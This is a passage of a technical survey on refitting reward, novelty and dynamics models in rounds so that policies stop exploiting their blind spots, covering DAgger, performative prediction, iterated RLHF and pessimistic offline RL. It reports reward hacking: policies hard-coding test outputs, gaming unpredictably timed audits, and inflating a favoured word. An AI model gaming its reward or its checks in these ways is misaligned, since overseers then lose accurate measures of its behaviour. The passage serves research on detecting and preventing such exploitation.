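### Queries that never reach the blind spot

The proof also assumes that the agent measures distances between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. With a learned estimator, the query rule becomes circular, because the agent never asks about states where the estimator wrongly reports low uncertainty. If the agent in the toy example asks whenever u exceeds 1, it would ask about C, where u is 2.5, but not about B, where u is 0.2. The policy goes to B, but the estimator receives labels only from regions it already flags, so refitting never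 corrects its error at B.

SafeDAgger has this loop because it discards the states that its safety network classifies as safe before the expert labels anything, then retrains the network on what remains. ThriftyDAgger partly avoids the loop because its risk estimate also trains on the stretches where the robot acted alone, and the robot can detect on its own whether it reached the goal. If the robot keeps failing in a state that looks familiar, the estimated risk there should rise until the robot requests help. Because this correction depends on repeated failures, it suits tasks where failing means dropping a ring, but not tasks where the first failure is a catastrophe.

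Random audits are a more general solution. An auditor checks each step with a fixed probability p, regardless of the estimator's output. If the policy spends a share q of its steps in a blind spot, the first audit there comes after 1/(pq) steps on average. A policy that always chooses B has q = 1, so auditing 1% of steps finds the problem after about 100 steps. Random audits therefore work best on blind spots that the policy exploits heavily. If the policy enters a blind spot only once in 100,000 steps, the same audits take about ten million steps to find it, and the policy will have visited it about 100 times by then.

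Audits also measure how far to trust the estimator. If 1,000 random audits of low-penalty steps find no large error, we can say with 95% confidence that such errors occur on fewer than about 0.3% of those steps. This figure applies only to the policy that produced the steps, so the audits have to continue as the policy changes. The policy must also be unable to predict which steps will be audited, or it could learn to behave well only on those. For a robot that trains in imagination, audits can't cover many of the states because, as noted earlier, those states have no true label to collect.

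The random queries in the guarantee are not audits in this full sense, because they improve the agent's choice among candidate policies but never correct its measure of distance, which the proof assumes is accurate.

### Judges and automatic checkers

Human raters can label any text that a language model produces, but the policy can influence the raters. Wang and colleagues describe how training rewards an authoritative tone or neat formatting if people tended to approve of these in the preference data.

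A stronger language model can do the rating at much lower cost. However, its labels reflect that model's estimate of human preferences, including its blind spots and stylistic biases, which the policy can learn to exploit. Automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code or answer keys for mathematics, are precise about what they check, but a policy can pass them by guessing the right answer and inventing the reasoning, or by writing a program that hard-codes the expected outputs.

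A judge's average accuracy matters less for correcting a blind spot than whether its errors are independent of the reward model's. Suppose one judge is right 95% of the time but errs exactly where the reward model does, while another is right only 80% of the time but makes errors unrelated to the reward model's. At B, where the reward model is wrong, the first judge is always wrong too, so refitting on its labels confirms the mistake, while the second is still right 80% of the time.

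### Membership labels and pseudo-labels

A membership label is easy to obtain and correctly records where a sample came from, even for an imagined state. But B and C would get the same label, although one is terrible and the other is good.

Pseudo-labels can be limited to actions that the dataset lacks, as in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Their method, PBRL, measures uncertainty, U(s,a), as the standard deviation of value estimates across an ensemble of critics. On recorded steps, each critic's target includes a penalty for uncertainty at the next state. Bai and colleagues found that this penalty did not sufficiently control the critics' values for unrecorded actions.

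PBRL therefore also takes a state s from the dataset, lets the current policy choose an action a there, and trains each critic k toward the target

y_k(s,a) = max{0, Q_k(s,a) − β · U(s,a)}

where Q_k is the critic's current value and β sets the strength of the penalty. The state is real, but nobody recorded what follows this action in it, so the critic's own lowered value stands in for the missing measurement.

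Suppose two critics value B at 2.8 and 3.2, so their mean is 3.0 and U is 0.2. With β = 1, the targets are 2.6 and 3.0. Once the critics fit these targets, the mean is 2.8, but U is still 0.2 because both values fell by the same amount, so the next targets are lower again. If nothing pulled the values back up, the mean would fall below A's score of 0.9 after eleven rounds. In practice, training on the recorded data also affects the values at B, because the same networks produce the values for B and for the recorded data.

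The downward pressure is proportional to the critics' disagreement. If both critics valued B at 3.0, U would be zero, the target would equal the current value, and the error would remain. C's value would fall much faster than B's because the critics disagree far more about C, even though C's true reward is 2.5. The pseudo-label therefore strengthens the penalty only where the critics already disagree.

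Bai and colleagues start with a large β and reduce it during training, arguing that the value and uncertainty estimates become more accurate. That is plausible near the recorded data, but training adds no new evidence about actions far from it to justify the smaller penalty. PBRL still outperformed the methods it was compared with on a standard offline benchmark, and Bai and colleagues prove that it gives a valid uncertainty penalty when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Some methods for hardening reward models make the stronger assumption that any answer an attacking policy finds is a bad one.

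### A model that rates its own answers

Language models can also supply their own reward labels. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model both to answer and to judge, so the judge changes along with the policy. For an open-ended request, the model writes eight answers and scores them, and those scores are the reward. The rest of the training uses outside labels. On mathematics and coding problems, a checker verifies the answers. On preference data, the model ranks several existing answers, and its reward depends on how well its ranking matches the recorded one. The first 100 training steps use only outside labels, so that the model becomes a reasonable judge before it starts to score its own answers.

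A seven-billion-parameter model trained with all three kinds of data scored 44.84 on a test of following instructions, compared with 42.24 when trained against a separate, frozen reward model. Lu and colleagues also trained a model without the preference data and tested it as a judge on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. It scored 62.39, compared with about 85 for mixtures that included preference data and 57.22 for the untrained base model. On the safety questions, the model without preference data scored 61.35, below the base model's 65.81. It had still trained on checked answers to mathematics and coding problems, so those true labels did little to make it a good judge of other things.

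The paper also presents the model as a "self-taught referee" that beats a dedicated reward model on RewardBench, 85.15 to 83.55. But the model that scored 85.15 was trained on a mixture with no open-ended requests, so it had never trained on its own scores. The result is evidence for combining preference data with checked reasoning problems, but it does not show whether self-rating improves a judge.

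Wang and colleagues cite this work as showing that self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable judge, and that outside human preference data is strictly necessary. They warn that without this data, the policy and its judge can settle on the same shortcuts. Something similar happened to the models that Ye and colleagues trained on the models' own majority answers. Lu and colleagues are more cautious and limit their conclusion to training that starts from a base model. The preference rankings in their method can also come from AI models instead of people, so the experiment is better evidence that labels must come from outside the loop than that they must come from humans.

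## Refitting in rounds with true labels

When an outside source can supply true labels, an engineer can refit in rounds. Each round repeats the same steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Get true labels for those states, or for a sample of them.
3. Add the labelled states to the dataset.
4. Refit the novelty estimator, dynamics model or reward model on the dataset.
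5. Retrain the policy against the refitted model.

In the toy example, one round adds the measured −5 at B to the data, and the policy moves to A. But a realistic problem has many blind spots, and the retrained policy may find another one. Results from imitation learning give a bound on how bad the best policy found across the rounds can be. Research on "performative prediction" gives conditions under which repeated refitting converges.

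### DAgger's bound

DAgger, the imitation algorithm mentioned in the previous section, is the simplest case. Its labels are the actions the expert would take, and it refits the policy itself.

The alternative to refitting in rounds is to train once, on states the expert visited. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that if the learner picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of those states, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. One mistake can put the learner in a state the expert never entered, and it may keep making mistakes for the rest of the run. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, T²ε is 100. If each step costs at most 1, the bound guarantees nothing, because no run can cost more than 100 anyway.

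The bound is much better if the error rate is ε on the states the learner itself visits. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 5, the extra cost in the example is at most 5 instead of 100. If even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

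DAgger is designed to give the learner a low error rate on the states it visits. The expert acts in the first round. In later rounds the learner acts, the expert labels every state the learner visits, and the next policy trains on all the data collected so far.

The proof treats this as online learning, in which a learner repeatedly commits to a policy and only then finds out how it will be scored. In round i, the score ℓ_i(π) is the average error of policy π on the states that the current policy π_i visited. The learner's regret after N rounds, written γ_N, is its average error minus that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight, ε_N. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, even if an opponent picks the scores. Since the best of N numbers is never worse than their average,

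min over i of ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) = ε_N + γ_N

The left side is the best policy's error on the states it visits itself, which the bound uTε requires. Choosing the policy that does best on all data so far is called follow-the-leader, and it is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, the regret adds only a constant to the total cost.

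The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last one, so someone has to identify it by testing. The bound is loose if no policy of the chosen type can match the expert across all the pooled states, because ε_N then stays large.

### Why the old data stay in the dataset

Training only on the latest round's data loses the guarantee, because that rule isn't a no-regret algorithm. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of the problem. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the prediction determines the outcome, which is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower.

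Refitting to the latest outcome gives the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, each with a squared error of 1, the largest possible. Refitting to the average of all outcomes gives 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, which approaches 1/2. The squared error then approaches 1/4, the lowest that any fixed prediction can achieve here.

Ross and colleagues saw something similar in the game *Super Mario Bros.*, where they compared DAgger with several settings of an older algorithm, SEARN. The most extreme setting, in which each new policy learns only from the latest states and fully replaces the one before, was unstable in the game. On a handwriting task, where the program reads a word letter by letter, the same setting did about as well as DAgger. They attribute this to the program's earlier guesses having little effect on its later inputs, since only the previous letter carries over.

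DAgger did well on both a kart-racing game and *Super Mario Bros.* In the kart-racing game, which used a human expert, it collected one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. A learner trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a learner trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings had no examples of what to do right next to one.

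### Dynamics models and the exploration half

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same method to dynamics models, with the measured next state as the true label. "Agnostic" means they don't assume any model in the chosen class is exactly right.

They first analyse a model that trains once on a fixed dataset. With J as total cost, so that lower is better, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

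J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½ (c_π̂ + c_π′) · H · ε_model

for any other policy π′. Here ε_plan measures how far the planner falls short of π′ inside the model, ε_model is the model's prediction error on the dataset, and H is a constant that grows with the length of the task. The factor c_π compares where a policy goes with where the data are. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often π visits them and how often the dataset contains them. If the policy spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.01% of the data, c_π is at least 2,000.

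The c_π′ term is unavoidable, because the learner can match a good policy only if the data cover the states that policy visits. The problem is c_π̂, because nobody knows before training which states the learned policy will visit. Ross and Bagnell point out that a model can badly underestimate costs in states where it has little data, which pushes the policy toward those states. The c_π̂ term in the bound reflects this exploitation, which the first section describes.

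Refitting in rounds eliminates c_π̂. In each round, half the new data come from running the current policy and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's flights with some noise added. The bound for the best policy in the sequence becomes

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + c_π′ · H · (ε_class + ε_regret)

where ε_class is the lowest error that any model in the class can achieve on the pooled data, and ε_regret shrinks to zero over the rounds. The even split explains the change. The model's average error is half its error on the policy's states plus half its error on the exploration states, so a small average forces both to be small.

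The exploration half is meant to cover options like C, which the policy never visits on its own. If the exploration distribution includes C, refitting still makes the correction.

The share of exploration data also has to stay at about half. If exploration happens only at the start, its share of the pool shrinks each round, and a model too simple to fit all the data will become less accurate on the exploration data as it fits the current policy's states better. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng works this way, using expert flights only in the first round.

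Ross and Bagnell compared the methods on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, repeating each experiment 20 times. In the hovering tests, refitting in rounds performed well with all three exploration distributions they tried. Training once on a fixed dataset performed well with only one of the three in each test. Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then levelled off. Refitting still worked in a test where the controls took effect a step late, a delay that no model in the class could represent exactly.

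The theorem also helps to diagnose failure. If the planner works well and the exploration data cover good behaviour, but the rounds still do not produce a good policy, no model in the class fits the pooled data and the engineer needs a better class. Low error on a fixed dataset does not support the same inference when a policy fails.

Neither of these algorithms subtracts an uncertainty penalty. Zhou, Li and Wang (2019), in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*, put one inside the loop. Their method, POMBU, trains an ensemble of neural dynamics models on real transitions, and uses their disagreement to estimate the variance D of the value of each action. When it updates the policy, it subtracts

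α · Σ |r − 1| · √D

where r is the new probability of an action divided by the old one. Leaving behaviour unchanged costs nothing, and changing it costs more where the value is uncertain. To gather data, POMBU trains separate exploration policies that receive √D as a bonus. The same estimate therefore attracts data collection and restrains the policy, and the ensemble gets real outcomes from the places it was unsure about. Zhou and colleagues report that POMBU learned faster and ended up better than leading policy optimisation methods. Blind spots attract no bonus, however, so correcting one depends on a policy going there for some other reason.

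### When repeated refitting settles

The bounds so far allow the policy to keep changing forever, as long as one policy along the way is good. Perdomo and colleagues ask when the changes stop. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data. For example, a bank that predicts a default and charges a higher interest rate makes the default more likely.

For a reward model, let θ be the model's parameters. Training a policy against the model leads to a distribution of visited states, D(θ), and refitting the model on true labels for those states gives new parameters G(θ). The model is stable if G(θ) = θ, so that another round would change nothing. Whether the rounds reach such a point depends on three quantities:

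- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the visited states move when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. (The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's" distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.)
- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when either the parameters or the data change.
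- γ, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A large γ means that the data pin the best parameters down firmly.

The theorem states that refitting on the latest data changes distances by at most a constant factor:

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − θ′‖

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings the model closer to a single stable point, whatever its starting parameters.

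For example, let θ be the score that a reward model gives to an extra paragraph in a chatbot's answer. A higher score leads the policy to pad its answers more, which makes another paragraph worth less to the raters. Suppose the paragraph's true value to the raters is 1.5 − 0.5θ in one case and 2.2 − 1.2θ in another. With half the squared error as the loss, β and γ both equal 1, so the factor is 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The stable score is 1 in both cases.

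| Score of an extra paragraph | Factor 0.5, latest data | Factor 1.2, latest data | Factor 1.2, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Round 1 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Round 2 | 1.25 | 2.44 | 1.12 |
| Round 3 | 0.88 | −0.73 | 1.03 |
| Round 4 | 1.06 | 3.07 | 1.01 |

At 0.5, the error halves every round and falls below 1% of its initial size after seven rounds. At 1.2, each refit overcorrects by more than the last, and after ten rounds the error would be about six times its initial size. Pooling the data stabilizes even this case, because each new round moves the average less than the one before.

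If the factor is above 1, refitting is no longer guaranteed to settle, but it still may, because ε, β and γ describe the worst case. Perdomo and colleagues show that each condition matters by constructing examples in which refitting never settles when that condition fails. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, this can happen at any sensitivity above zero.

The condition also tightens when each round supplies only a finite sample of labels. The factor must then be below 0.5, and the first column of the table would be right at that limit. The number of labels the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data, so for data like images or text, the theorem is more useful for explaining what makes refitting settle than for planning how many labels to collect.

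### A stable model can still be a bad one

The natural measure of a model's quality here is its average loss on the states its own policy visits. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss also changes only gradually with the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of the model that minimises this average loss, where L limits how fast the loss changes. When the sensitivity ε is low, retraining until the model is stable is therefore nearly as good as minimising the average loss directly.

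*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem whose only stable point becomes the worst possible model once the factor exceeds 0.5. Refitting still converges for any factor below 1, so at 0.8 it would reliably lead to the worst model.

The best model by this measure may still produce a bad policy, because the measure only covers prediction. In the toy example, the loop settles on A after receiving the true label at B. The model predicts A's reward correctly, every further round confirms the prediction, and the policy never collects the 2.5 available at C. A convergence theorem does not address this failure, but the exploration half of Ross and Bagnell's method does.

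### Which assumptions neural networks break

A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the network's weights but not its outputs, so the loss cannot have a single lowest point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that repeated refitting has no convergence guarantee if any of the three conditions fails.

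*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of the problem by making the distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. Two networks with the same outputs then count as the same model. This suits reward models, since a policy responds only to the scores it receives. A loss such as squared error is also strongly convex in the predictions, even though it isn't convex in the weights.

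The remaining factor is sensitivity, which depends more on the policy's training than on the model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) points out that small changes in a reward model can greatly change the best policy. In the toy example, if A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.89, raising B's score by 0.02 moves every visit from A to B.

Developers of language models usually soften this with a penalty on the policy's divergence from its starting point. Under such a penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/weight), so a larger weight makes the policy respond more gradually to changes in reward. Wolf and colleagues use a weight of 0.0001, at which raising one answer's reward by 0.001 multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real training stops well short of this optimum, which limits the jump, but nobody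 has a bound on ε for such a system.

The evidence on whether refitting works for neural networks therefore has to come from experiments.

### Fresh labels in the 2017 experiments

Mixing labelling with policy training is as old as deep reinforcement learning from preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without access to the true reward. People compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, and a reward model was fitted to their comparisons. The agent kept training against this model while new comparisons came in.

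To test whether the timing of the comparisons mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran a version in which all of them came from the start of training. The number of labels stayed the same, at 700 for the robots and generally 5,500 for the games, and a program that knew the true reward supplied them. The reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the agents performed poorly. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to be interleaved with training.

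The labelling rate fell in inverse proportion to the training time so far, so the second million steps received about as many labels as the next two million. This schedule gives the policy a decent reward model early on, when a bad one could do lasting harm, and still provides labels to correct it later.

Christiano and colleagues also chose which clips to compare based on how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed about them. On some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. That fits the problem with uncertainty-triggered queries described earlier, although they attribute it only to their approximation being crude.

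### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now the standard way to train a language model on people's preferences. In basic RLHF, the developer collects people's comparisons of answers once. In iterated RLHF, the developer collects new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrains the reward model and optimises the policy again.

Wolf and colleagues studied how refitting in rounds affects overoptimisation, which begins when raising the learned score starts to lower the true score. Human raters would have been expensive, so they measured the true score with a gold reward model of seven billion parameters instead. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million or 160 million.

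Each round started with 1,000 instructions. The latest policy wrote two answers to each, and the gold model picked the better one. A new reward model trained on these choices, and then the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. A four-round run took about 35 hours on one GPU.

Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero for policies that moved far from their starting point. By the fourth round, when the policy was restarted each round, gold scores stayed positive even at that distance. The gains flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four under every design.

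Average scores also understated the remaining gap. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of rewards from the learned and gold models, the distributions diverged again as the policy moved beyond the answers in its training data. They diverged in every round, but fastest in the first.

They varied three parts of the loop:

| Part of the loop | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything was best, the other two were close to each other |
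| Reward model | Latest, average of all, minimum of all, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters, while the average and minimum did much better at 160 million |
| Policy's starting point | Supervised checkpoint, previous policy, or a blend | The supervised checkpoint was most robust |

#### Pooling the data

The advantage of pooling agrees with the theory but supports it less strongly than it appears to, because most of the benefit may come from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons to train on, while the others had 1,000. The fixed-size sample also included old data, and it did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Wolf and colleagues explain the advantage the same way. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, since the old labels are already paid for and reusing them takes only computing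 time.

The two fixed-size options are better evidence about fresh labels because they prevented the collapse with no more comparisons than the first round used. So labeling the answers the policy currently gives helps even when the total amount of data stays the same. The test that used only the latest data had four seeds instead of eight, but the fixed-size sample also supports this conclusion.

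#### Restarting the policy

The supervised checkpoint is the policy after training on example answers and before any reinforcement learning. Restarting from it each round discards the previous round's optimisation, but it was still the most robust choice. When training continued from the previous policy instead, an overoptimised policy usually stayed overoptimised. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

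Wolf and colleagues link this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers become less varied. That would hamper recovery because if both answers in a pair have the same flaw, the rater's choice contains no information about it, and the policy rarely produces the better answer that training would need to reinforce.

The blend moves the policy's weights part of the way back to their values at the start of the round. Performance improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

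Restarting also brings the loop closer to the theory of Perdomo and colleagues, which requires that the same model always lead to the same data distribution. A policy that restarts from a fixed checkpoint roughly satisfies this, because its behaviour depends only on the current reward model and randomness in training. A policy carried over from earlier rounds also depends on every reward model it has trained against, so the convergence result would not apply even at a low sensitivity.

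The whole study used small models and a rater whose labels were always consistent. Human labels are noisier and cost more, so further rounds could stop helping at a quite different point.

### Tests from 2026

Several studies from 2026 test refitting on other or larger models. Their results are less encouraging than those of Wolf and colleagues, but none is a direct replication because they address different questions.

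In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterated RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that retraining can reinforce the errors it should remove. They treat the loop as a leader-follower game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by refitting. Standard training optimises the policy as if the reward model would stay fixed. In small experiments, the resulting collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. Such a model cannot be right everywhere, so the data the policy generates determine where it is wrong.

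They then derive the reward that a policy would maximise if it anticipated the refit. This reward is the current score plus a term for how each answer would shift the reward model. If the reward model trains on squared error, the term is, in the simplest case, proportional to the true value minus the estimated value. With a multiplier of 0.5 and no uncertainty penalty, B in the toy example would score 3.0 + 0.5 × (−8) = −1.0, A would stay at 1.0, and C would rise to 2.25.

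So a policy with foresight would avoid B before the refit and even choose C. But this calculation uses the true values of B and C, which are the labels the loop was supposed to collect. Gauthier and colleagues use an estimate instead that doesn't need the true values. On Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, they report better-aligned answers than with standard iterated RLHF.

Correct labels can also lead a reward model to favour the wrong feature. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model so that, for certain prompts, its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 then compared the answers and preferred the better ones, as did people in a survey. A comparison records which answer won but not why, so the reward model learned to favour the word itself. After one round of reinforcement learning, the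 share of answers containing it rose from 19% to 100%. Hahm and colleagues report that iterated RLHF did not fix the problem without making the answers worse. More labels of the same kind don't help if the policy rarely writes a good answer without the flaw.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested the refit directly, on clinical counselling and creative writing. Retraining the reward model on the exploits found during training did not stop the policy from exploiting it. The model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. The reward model may have learned little from the new data, or ordinary test comparisons may seldom involve the exploits, in which case even a successful correction would have little effect on accuracy. The policy's behaviour is better evidence, and it favours the paper's own method, which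 leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts separate penalties for bad patterns as they appear. These penalties can only address an exploit that already shows up in the policy's answers.

Some developers refit continuously instead of in rounds. *CoRe* (2026) does this for a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, after finding that the generator exploited a fixed reward model. Its training objective includes a safeguard to keep the reward model measuring quality as the reward model adapts. Continuous refitting still carries the risk Wang and colleagues warn about, that the policy and its evaluator will settle on the same shortcuts.

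How a developer spreads a limited number of true judgements over training also matters. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compared frequent random audits that imposed small fines on a policy with rare ones that imposed large fines, keeping the expected fine constant. The frequent audits improved the quality of the answers, as rated by a judge, while the rare ones barely changed it. Fining a policy is not the same as refitting its reward model, but the result suggests that many small checks during training work better than one large batch. In the same study, a reward model's capacity mattered more than whether it came from the same model family as the policy. Wolf and colleagues also got better results from larger reward models.

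## Dynamics models trained against the policy

Refitting in rounds requires new true labels each round. A team with only a fixed dataset can instead train the dynamics model to lower the policy's return as far as the recorded data allow. In the toy example, this lowers the estimate at B until the policy moves to A.

The low estimate at B is a pseudo-label, not a measurement. It rests on the assumption that anything the data do not rule out could be true. The effect resembles refitting B as unknown, but no novelty estimator has to flag B first.

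### The worst model that still fits the data

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, gave this idea the form that later methods build on. Their algorithm first fits a model P̂ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the recorded next states most probable. It then considers every model P in the chosen class that satisfies

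average over the dataset of TV(P̂(·|s,a), P(·|s,a))² ≤ ξ

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The algorithm returns the maximin policy for this set.

The average covers only recorded states and actions, so the limit is looser where data are scarce. If an action makes up a share q of the dataset, a model that uses the whole limit on that action can reach a distance of √(ξ/q) there. With ξ = 0.001, that distance is 0.1 for an action that makes up 10% of the data and 1 for one that makes up 0.1%, which is no restriction. If the dataset lacks an action, only the choice of model class restricts the prediction for it.

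The method therefore needs no new labels and no uncertainty estimate for each state. Uehara and Sun's guarantee requires only that the model fit the data on average and that the model class contain the true dynamics, whereas MOPO's requires a large enough penalty at every state and action.

### What the guarantee covers

Let V(π) be the true return of policy π, and V_low(π) its return under the worst model in the set. If the set contains the true dynamics, V_low(π) is never above V(π). For the learned policy π̂ and any other policy π\*,

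V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π\*) − V_low(π̂) ≤ V(π\*) − V_low(π\*)

The first step holds because V_low(π̂) is at most V(π̂), and the second because π̂ has the highest V_low of all policies. The right-hand side no longer contains π̂, so the bound on the shortfall depends only on how pessimistic the set is about π\*, and we don't need to know in advance which states the learned policy will visit. Ross and Bagnell's method needed new data every round to achieve this, but the maximin policy needs only the existing data.

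The data still have to cover π\*. Uehara and Sun measure this with a coefficient C(π\*), which compares a model's error where π\* goes with its error on the data:

C(π\*) = max over models P of [average TV(P, P_true)² where π\* goes] / [average TV(P, P_true)² on the data]

The coefficient is never larger than the corresponding ratio of visits in Ross and Bagnell's bound. With n recorded transitions and |M| models in the class, the following holds with probability 1 − δ, up to constants:

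V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ (1 − γ)⁻² · √( C(π\*) · ln(|M|/δ) / n )

The learned policy therefore performs at least comparably to every policy that the data cover. If π\* always chooses C and the data contain no C, the coefficient can be infinite, and the bound then guarantees nothing, including the reward of 2.5.

The bound is also too loose for deciding how much data to collect, though it is useful for showing which quantities matter. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, but the first factor is 10,000. If C(π\*) is 100, the logarithm is 20 and the constants equal 1, the bound falls below 100 only after 20 million transitions.

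### A dispute over the proof

Uehara and Sun also propose a version of the algorithm that is easier to compute. It admits every model whose average log-likelihood on the data is within a fixed margin of the best model's. In the paper that introduced ROMBRL (described below), Chen and colleagues state in a footnote that the analysis of this version is incorrect, and they name two lemmas. One is meant to show that the set of admitted models contains the true dynamics, and the other that every model in the set predicts well on the data distribution. The theorem needs both. The footnote does not explain the error.

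The objection doesn't apply to the version based on total variation, which has its own proof and was the starting point for practical work. The likelihood version has other theoretical support. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) analyses it directly and derives a tighter bound, but with a different definition of coverage. The paper says its main result does not hold under Uehara and Sun's definition, so that result does not settle whether their original theorem is true.

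Chen and colleagues prove a theorem of their own, for a set that limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of how far apart two distributions are) from the best-fitting model to ε. If the set contains the true dynamics with high probability, the shortfall is at most

√C(π\*) · (1 − γ)⁻² · √( 4ε + c · ( √(L/N) + L/N ) )

where N is the number of transitions, L is a logarithm that grows with the size of the set, and c is a constant. The coverage coefficient is the same, but the bound shrinks more slowly with more data. Halving the part that depends on N takes about 16 times as many transitions, compared with four times in Uehara and Sun's theorem.

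They also derive values of ε large enough for the set to contain the true dynamics. For the Gaussian models common in robotics, the derivation assumes many recorded transitions from each state-action pair. A robot with real-valued joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so in practice someone has to choose ε.

### RAMBO: a gradient for the model

Uehara and Sun's method is hard to implement as defined, because it requires finding the worst model in a set of neural networks. The most widely used attempt to do this in practice is *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022), which replaces the exact search with gradient steps that lower the policy's return. ARMOR, covered in the next section, is another such attempt.

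The first ingredient is the derivative of the return with respect to the model's parameters, φ. Let T(s′,r|s,a) be the probability that the model gives to next state s′ and reward r. The value of a state inside the model is

V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_{s′,r} T(s′,r|s,a) · (r + γV(s′))

A small change in φ affects V(s) by changing the probabilities T at this step and by changing the value V(s′) of the next state. The change in V(s′) has the same form one step later. Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly therefore leaves a sum over all the states the policy visits in the model, and each state contributes only the change in T. Writing the gradient of T as T times the gradient of log T turns this sum into an average over samples:

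∇V = E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)) · ∇log T(s′,r|s,a) ]

Here Q(s,a) is the average value of taking action a in state s. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all outcomes always sum to 1.

Suppose the model predicts that a robot keeps walking with probability 0.9, which is worth 3, and falls with probability 0.1, which is worth −5. The average is 2.2, so walking is 0.8 above average and falling is 7.2 below it. A step that lowers V makes walking less likely and falling more likely. Rigter and colleagues point out that this is the ordinary method for training a policy, applied to the model, with next states and rewards as its "actions".

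The values V and Q come from the critic that also trains the policy. That critic learns partly from imagined data, so its errors can steer the model in the wrong direction.

### RAMBO's loss and training loop

Without a constraint, the model would simply predict disaster everywhere. The textbook remedy is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier, and to adjust that multiplier until the constraint holds. Rigter and colleagues simplify this by fixing the multiplier and by measuring fit with the ordinary log-likelihood. The model then minimises

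λ · V − average over the dataset of log T(s′,r|s,a)

Here, λ sets how strongly the model is trained against the policy, whereas in earlier sections it was the penalty weight. Most benchmark runs use λ = 0.0003. On recorded transitions, the likelihood term dominates and the predictions stay accurate. Elsewhere, only the first term directly affects the predictions.

The training loop has these steps:

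1. Fit seven networks to the data by maximum likelihood and keep the five that predict best on 1,000 held-out transitions.
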